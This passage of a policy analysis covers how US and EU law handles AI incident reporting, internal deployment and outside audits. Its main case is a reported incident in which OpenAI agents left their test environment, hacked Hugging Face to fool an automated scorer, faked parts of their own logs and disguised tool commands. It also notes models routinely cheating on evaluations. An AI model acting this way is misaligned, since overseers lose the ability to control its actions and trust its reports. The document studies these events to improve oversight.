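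The EU's law has this problem too. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also consider capabilities, but Caputo expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an office with limited staff a clear point at which to stop investigating. He thought officials would have to stretch the Act's reference to training compute "quite far" to include compute used for reasoning.

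OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released around the time SB 1047 was vetoed, showed how quickly a threshold could become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that experts disagree about whether the bill would have covered o1. It almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Post-training, the stage that refines a model after pretraining, once used about 1% of the total, but by 2025 outside observers put it at 10 to 20% for new models. Developers also use existing models to generate training data, and a law may not specify whether that work counts. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the data. If both count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, but if only the training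 counts, the model is below it. Two states with the same threshold could classify the same model differently, and a company could plan its training around the interpretation that suits it.

Thresholds can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones, and regulators spend their time on the wrong companies. SB 1047 included the $100 million cost requirement partly to prevent this.

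Caputo did not rule out a return to scaling, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful new models to exceed existing thresholds anyway. Training compute is therefore a reasonable first filter for finding the largest developers, but it is much weaker as the only filter because it may miss models that are small, cheap and very capable. Caputo would also have regulators watch data, the computing power models use when answering, and new research methods.

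### Precise rules and open standards

With a precise threshold such as 10^26 operations, a company can know in advance whether the law applies, but it can also stop just short. A phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" is open enough to cover dangers that no legislator foresaw, but people can reasonably disagree about what it means.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued that precise rules take more work to write and open standards take more work to apply, so writing a precise rule is most worthwhile when the conduct is common. Serious AI incidents are still fairly rare and differ from one another, which is an argument for open standards.

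That argument depends on a court or agency eventually applying the standard. With a closed system, the company applies it first, in private. If its lawyers decide that an incident is not reportable, there may be no report for anyone else to review. An open standard in a reporting law therefore gives the company more discretion than the same wording would in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim knows about the injury and can sue.

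### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, although only California's law was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the information that was public at the time. Three of the definition's four categories require someone to have been harmed.

| Category | Harm required | Hugging Face incident |
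|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Death or bodily injury | Not met |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not met |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | None | Disputed |

In the third row, OpenAI's agents left the environment that was supposed to contain them and attacked an outside company. The statute counts this as a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, though many people would call it one regardless.

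That leaves deception. The fourth category has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might just have used every available means to complete the task, and that outsiders didn't know whether they had tried to hide it. Later evidence that agents faked parts of their own logs makes this element much easier to meet.

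The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception lets companies test for dangerous behaviour without having to report it each time a test elicits it. OpenAI's evaluation tested whether the agents could complete set cyberattack tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real business. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents showed the offensive cyber behaviour the company had asked for. That reading seems weaker, because the exception covers deception of the developer, not hacking in general.

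Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. The event caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Almost any improvement in AI increases what a model could do in the wrong circumstances, so it is hard to say which increases are material.

The opposite view is also reasonable. The law refers to what an incident demonstrates about risk, so the damage need not be large. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. Someone who thinks agents able to do this to Hugging Face could do it to a hospital network or a power company might well find the increase material.

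At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their investigation later that month, so there was still little public evidence about deception when he testified. Even with better evidence, the state could have reached the same conclusion on catastrophic risk.

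A spokesperson for the agency defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, was not to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair point about ordinary incidents, such as criminals stealing an AI company's payroll records, but it fits this one poorly because the attackers were the company's own AI agents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

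Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack because the bill had several ways to trigger the reporting duty. Its final wording would have made reporting more likely, but not certain. Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or if important technical controls failed. Neither category required deception or injury, and the bill had no exception for evaluations. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The argument about whether the Hugging Face hack increased a much larger risk would therefore have arisen under SB 1047 too.

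The gap extends beyond one incident. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those events either. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

### Does the EU's law cover testing?

European lawyers disagree about a more basic matter, which is whether the AI Act applies to a model while its developer is still testing it. The dispute turns on three parts of Article 2:

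- Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service in the EU. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign organisations whose systems produce output for use there.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
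- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed case that the Act largely covers internal deployment. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. He begins with the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent has arguably put that agent into service.

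This works for AI systems, but for general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. Pistillo therefore relies on Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Companies nearly always do this with models they use internally, because a model needs software, tools and permissions before it can do much work.

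He then argues that the scientific exemption is narrow, because it requires scientific research to be the "sole purpose" and Recital 25 distinguishes such research from research aimed at products. He compares this with EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a model that researchers train purely to study deception would be exempt, but an internal agent that helps build the company's next commercial model would not.

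Several things count against his reading:

- The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
- Recital 97 also exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this principle himself when he rejects a broad reading of another recital.
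- Scientific research can be enormous, as at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and EU data protection law defines it broadly enough to include privately funded work.

Pistillo acknowledges that the question is open and discusses most of these objections. His best reply is about the purpose of the law. If the exclusion for models were complete, the Act would cover weak AI systems that a company used internally but not its strongest ones. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. His reading seems the better one for agents that staff use in everyday work, though a court would have to accept several steps of argument to reach it.

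It helps less with OpenAI's test, because Pistillo concedes that Article 2(8) arguably exempts what happens before any deployment, internal or external. His memorandum leaves open exactly which activities qualify, while a shorter summary, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), lists planning, pretraining and post-training. A cyber evaluation of an unreleased model looks like the "testing" that Article 2(8) names. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers thought the research exemption put such tests outside the Act.

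The Commission takes a broader view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". The article also reports that the Commission thought OpenAI had missed a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. So the Commission apparently believes that an escape during testing can be reportable, a conclusion California rejected for the later and better-known incident.

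The two European positions can be partly reconciled. The Act may require a company to manage risks throughout the development of a model that it eventually sells, even though it does not apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory. But this rule would be awkward, because whether a company had a duty on the day of a test could depend on whether it released the model months later.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Some of those powers are poorly suited to such models. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it cannot recall one that nobody outside the company has. The Act may be easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, since Arnold and Llerena describe only the second model as unreleased. If Sol was already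 on the EU market, the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market would be much harder to invoke.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations and may rely on a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court may eventually have to decide whether that theory is compatible with Article 2(8).

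Companies could also exploit a broad exemption. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives hypothetical examples from medical AI, such as moving deployment offshore or adding live data to a supposedly simulated environment. A frontier developer could similarly keep calling an agent experimental long after its engineers had come to depend on it.

### Systems that keep changing

Even a law that clearly covers internal use may require an assessment only at certain moments, as product law often does. An inspector can approve a kettle because the next thousand will be much the same. But an internal AI system may get new training, tools and permissions every week, and engineers may copy it and adapt each copy to a different job.

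In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks dealt with both problems. One was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Framework | Coverage of internal use | Assessment of changing systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probable, but with uncertain research exemptions | Provider reassesses after a "material" change, and judges what is material |
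| California SB 53 | Explicit, but "extensively" is undefined | Quarterly summaries and yearly framework reviews; company sets its own criteria for updates |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, for models with a connection to New York | Much the same as California |
| Federal bill | Developers must supply material on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | Treats deployment as a single event, with yearly updates to Congress |

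The EU's approach is the best of these in principle, because it ties a new assessment to what has changed. Under the Code of Practice, more computing power or access to new tools can be a reason to update a model's report. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and a long series of small changes can add up to a large one. If a system improved by 1% a day on some measure, no single day's change would look important, but after 90 days the system would have improved by a factor of about 2.4 (1.01^90).

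California's quarterly summaries limit how long such changes can go unmentioned. They do not require the company to retest the system after each change, and a dangerous ability could appear and cause harm between summaries. Kwon and Casper say the reports may be "snapshots of moving targets". A fixed schedule is still a useful backstop for the EU's approach, because a company cannot avoid reporting by calling every change minor.

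### Redrafting the duty

OpenAI itself has since called for a stronger SB 53. The simplest amendment would drop the requirement of death or injury from the categories for loss of control and stolen weights. Arnold and Llerena would go further by basing reporting on how much the government could learn from an incident. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of their safety measures. An incident would no longer have to involve deception to be reported, though deception would be enough.

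The main drawback would be over-reporting. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If every such attempt counted as deception, a large developer could have to file reports constantly, and an official might have to find the next Hugging Face incident among thousands of trivial cases. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports short and letting companies combine minor incidents in periodic ones. In urgent cases, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after it had contained the problem. This would reduce the paperwork, but agency staff would still have to read what was filed.

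A narrower amendment could require a report whenever a company's AI gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems. It would have covered the Hugging Face hack without any debate about deception or catastrophe. The test is fairly precise, and such events should be rare enough to report individually. The amendment would not cover a model that deceived only its own developer, so legislators would still need a broader category for failures inside the company.

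For systems used internally, Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A system might be covered once the company relies on its work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The law would then cover many supposedly experimental agents, and OpenAI's test would have met at least the last condition. But regulators would depend on the company to describe those facts accurately. A threshold for the total computing power used to run a system would be easier to verify, but it would cover harmless systems that run a lot and miss dangerous ones that run briefly.

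Legislators could also require a new assessment when a model shows a particular ability, such as sophisticated deception. Companies might then train models to do well on the official tests without making them safer. Continuous logging would make this harder, but it would create more work for companies and require officials who can interpret the logs.

An agency with the power to revise the categories, which New York's new office will have, could correct some of these mistakes as it learned from the reports. Arnold and Llerena favour giving agencies this power, but only for incident reports and the use of models that are not public.

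A badly designed duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a safety test costs a company $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost it $30 million. The expected saving is 0.1 × $30 million = $3 million, so the test is worth running. Now suppose the company must report any fault it finds, and each report costs it $25 million in legal work, delay and bad publicity. The expected saving falls to

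0.1 × ($30 million − $25 million) = $0.5 million,

which is less than the cost of the test. A company that considered only its own finances would stop looking.

These figures are invented, but any duty that depends on what a company discovers creates the same incentive. Confidential or anonymised reports would lower the cost of finding a fault. In the example, cutting the cost of a report to $15 million would raise the expected saving to $1.5 million and make the test worthwhile again. But too much confidentiality would keep useful warnings from other companies and the public.

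The law could instead require the tests themselves. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. Minimum standards would remove much of that incentive. Someone would then have to specify which tests are good enough and keep revising them as models change, a job SB 53 left to the developers.

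## Finding out what happened inside the company

The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because the agents attacked another company, which announced the breach. If they had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI might have been the only one to know. A duty to report such incidents has little effect if nobody outside a company can tell when it ignores that duty.

### What closure hides and what it makes possible

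Outsiders may not know that a purely internal model exists. Kwon and Casper point out that such a model produces none of the user complaints, academic tests and press coverage that follow a public release. New York will require large developers to identify themselves to the state, but not to list the systems they run. Officials therefore face a circular problem, because they need some information about an internal system to know what information to demand.

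Keeping a model closed also gives one company control of every copy. The company can log each use, correct a fault everywhere at once, or withdraw the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its unreleased model and cut off its own researchers' access. If the model's weights had been published, anyone with a copy could have kept running the model or retrained it to remove its safeguards.

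If a developer published a model's weights, outsiders could study that model, but they still would not see its training records or any stronger version the developer had kept back. Keeping the weights closed makes a dangerous model easier to stop, provided someone with the authority to stop it learns of the danger in time.

### What companies must disclose

Published safety frameworks are the easiest source to obtain. The developer writes the framework, and SB 53 lets it remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. When a large developer releases a model, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires it to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments. A vague framework is hard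 to break. If a company does break a promise, people can notice when it concerns something visible, such as a missing report on a new model, but they are unlikely to notice a skipped internal test.

Companies have also become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, rates how much 13 AI companies disclose on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people used their models after release. Part of the drop may come from changes in the questions and in the companies scored. The index does not measure whether the disclosures are true, and this edition came out before SB 53 took effect.

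Incident reports are more specific, but the developer decides which events qualify and writes the reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they rarely know what happens inside a company. If the state receives no reports, there may have been no incidents, or a company may have missed or concealed one.

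A simple calculation shows how little silence can prove. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of a reportable incident in a given year and would report it with probability r. If no report arrives, the chance that an incident happened anyway is

(1 − r) / (2 − r).

Silence from a very reliable company (r = 0.9) lowers the estimate to about 9%. Silence from an unreliable one (r = 0.2) lowers it only to about 44%, which is close to the original estimate. The starting figure is invented, and the state does not know the real value of r for any company.

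When a developer summarizes its own internal risk assessment, it controls both the evidence and the wording. The public usually cannot compare the summary with the fuller version, but METR did so with a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

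The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it sounded more certain than the private one. The difference mattered because the company's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That conclusion rested partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse.

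California's officials cannot routinely make such comparisons, because SB 53 gives them summaries without the underlying test data. By the August hearing on the Hugging Face hack, the law had been in force for seven months. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees it, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. She did not accuse any particular company of breaking the law.

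### Asking for the records

A formal request gives officials more control because they choose the questions. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials demand code, training data and even model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

The company also searches its own files and decides what matches the request. Officials can detect an omission only if the answer conflicts with something they already have, such as a victim's logs or an employee's account. A company may also refuse a request that has no legal force. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records about the hack with little success, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation and can issue subpoenas. The European Commission also has compulsory powers and has already sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

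### From the interface to the company's files

Outside tests let someone other than the developer produce evidence, but their value depends on how much access the tester gets. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They distinguished three kinds of access: to a model through an interface ("black-box"), to its weights and internal activity ("white-box"), and to information about how the company built and used it ("outside-the-box").

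| Access | What an evaluator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Ask questions and study the answers | Why the model gave an answer, and abilities the questions did not bring out |
| Weights and internals | Search systematically for failures, retrain the model, examine its internal activity | Training history and other versions |
| Company records | Read training documents, internal test results and logs | Anything the company did not record or hand over |

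Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether any prompt can make a model give instructions for a weapon. An evaluator with access only to the interface has to try prompts one after another. With the weights, the evaluator can use software to calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, then repeatedly make the most effective change. Evaluators can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse. They can use company records to check other things, such as whether the test was in the training data.

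Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues proposed giving evaluators software that lets them run white-box tests without receiving the weights, or having them work in secure rooms on company premises. These measures reduce the risk of theft, but an evaluator may still learn commercially valuable methods.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, adds the time an evaluator has as a dimension of access. It also proposes three standard access levels, ranging from an interface with minimal information to full internal access with comprehensive information. Labels like these would help the public interpret a company's statement that outsiders had tested its model, which could otherwise refer to only a few hours with a chatbot.

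Current practice does not always fit one level. For its preliminary assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an interface that also showed the model's reasoning. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. METR took no payment. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

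METR had deeper access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. The pilot covered AI agents that the companies used internally, and evaluators could examine internal models and their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This was an important advance on testing only what companies sell, but it depended on all four companies agreeing to take part.

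The company usually decides which model the evaluators test, for how long and with which safeguards turned on. If a test misses a dangerous ability, people may not find out until the model uses it. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, which is one reason to compare its test answers with logs of ordinary internal use.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI allowed an unusually detailed outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could see and what they had agreed not to examine.

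The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. After reading the agents' reasoning, they concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts of the attack had instead said that the agents wanted to steal the test answers.

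Further access also improved the inquiry. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, the company invited them back twice and added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their findings. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the report would have been less complete, and readers could not have judged how much was missing.

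OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose those dates because a model first gained administrator access to the software repository that the agents used for messages on 26 June, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. The dates make sense for a study of the attack itself, but OpenAI has disclosed that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

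The agreement also excluded from the inquiry the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not determine whether OpenAI had ignored warnings. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about "OpenAI's organizational failures". OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment.

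OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the inquiry. Citing intellectual property, it limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators could paraphrase others. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The withdrawal was probably a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances.

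There was so much evidence that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warned that these agents had worse judgement than human researchers and that the agents' work was hard to check. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents under investigation had made a tool appear to run one command while it ran another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated ones.

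METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It was more open about its dependence on being invited. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator that needs a company's invitation has a reason to be careful about how it criticises that company, even if it is unpaid.

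### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its next major inquiry, METR had more time and broader access but could publish less of its evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR again took no payment. The staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

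METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. They disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

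Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains more broadly that some information about models could help malicious users, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly convincing. If rivals could use a report on how quickly AI is improving itself to speed up their own work, publishing it could increase the danger it was meant to measure. But much of the useful evidence concerns methods that competitors would like to copy, so the same reason could justify keeping most of it secret. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

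METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, which would have left readers thinking they had seen the whole case. But readers still cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence well, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

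A regulator with qualified staff could read the full version in confidence and double-check the evaluators' reasoning without revealing valuable methods to competitors. California's "trust but verify" law does not guarantee such a review.

### Who chooses the auditor

Financial and environmental regulators have long dealt with a related problem. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may fear losing business if it reports honestly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

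Their two-year field experiment involved 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
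- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff measured some of the same pollution sources again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors missed about 88% of the plants over the limit. Many of their readings were just below the limit.

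Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement was not just due to finding more honest people. Plants audited under the reformed system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

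The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say exactly how much each contributed. Random assignment removed the fear of losing a client, and repeated measurements made lying riskier. Copying only one part of the reform might produce a much smaller effect.

Under the Illinois law, as in Gujarat's usual system, the audited company hires its own auditor. The law's rules on financial independence prevent obvious bribes, but they don't remove the auditor's incentive to keep a client. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the work for another five years has $10 million in future revenue at stake, even though no single payment depends on a favourable report.

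Illinois gives auditors access to unredacted documents, which would have solved one problem with voluntary inquiries. An auditor's failure to find violations would come to light if another investigator later found them. That is less likely if nobody independently repeats part of the auditor's work, which is why the second measurements in Gujarat mattered so much.

Under California's AB 1, the state would choose evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), on 7 December. It would also require companies to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, which should create records for the evaluators to examine.

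AB 1 would extend the reporting duty to loss-of-control incidents like last summer's. A company would have 24 hours to report one to the state, or one hour to notify an authority if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text.

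Having the state assign evaluators would address both METR's worry about future invitations and the auditor's fear of losing a client. But evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its assumptions. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim of Columbia University found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators and having a second team check some of their work would reduce this risk.

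Several features of the Gujarat experiment don't apply well to AI. Inspectors could measure particulate matter with standard equipment and compare it with a numerical limit, but AI researchers have no accepted way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of audits has advanced faster than the science of measuring such risks. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that outsiders can verify, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them.

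Her objection applies most strongly to audits of whether a model is safe. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept complete logs and reported the failures it found. A second team could repeat a random sample of those checks, much as the technicians did in Gujarat. Randomly assigning auditors would help less, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, many of whom have worked with the companies.

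### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal problems that a company has left out of its reports and that auditors did not know to look for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some of these employees through a new chapter of the state's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. It bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers or violations, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

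The whistleblower protection also helps employees in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Employees who win can recover their legal costs.

But a "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains billing software could have excellent evidence that an internal agent altered its logs, but fall outside the special protection because safety is not part of the job. Legislators removed the protection for contractors before the bill passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

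The employee's report must also concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. An employee who had wanted to warn the state about the Hugging Face hack could have struggled to meet that test, since officials later decided the incident was not reportable. The employee would need only reasonable cause to believe the incident met the test, but might still hesitate to risk a career on a lawyer's interpretation of "catastrophic".

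The section protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to newspapers. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law. An employee who reports dangerous conduct that no rule forbids can therefore lack protection under either law.

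New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Kwon and Casper note. The state's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. EU whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential online channel for reports.

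AB 1 would strengthen California's whistleblower protections. Extending them to contractors and to any employee with relevant evidence would make more sense than relying on job titles, since people outside safety teams can also notice that a system is behaving dangerously. Investigators would have to spend time on some false or malicious reports. But an employee who can identify a particular model, date or log gives officials a starting point, which they often lack when a system has never left the company.

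## Proving a breach and making the penalty matter

Officials who have a tip, an audit or a victim's logs still have to prove that the company broke a rule. SB 53 is unusual because the company writes much of the rule itself. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking rules it had written for itself.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what precautions a model needs. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said the rating triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated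 California’s new AI safety law*). It saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI had added other protections. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors to send suspicious traffic to a weaker model. Unlike the disputed safeguards, which protect against the model itself, these protect against people who misuse it.

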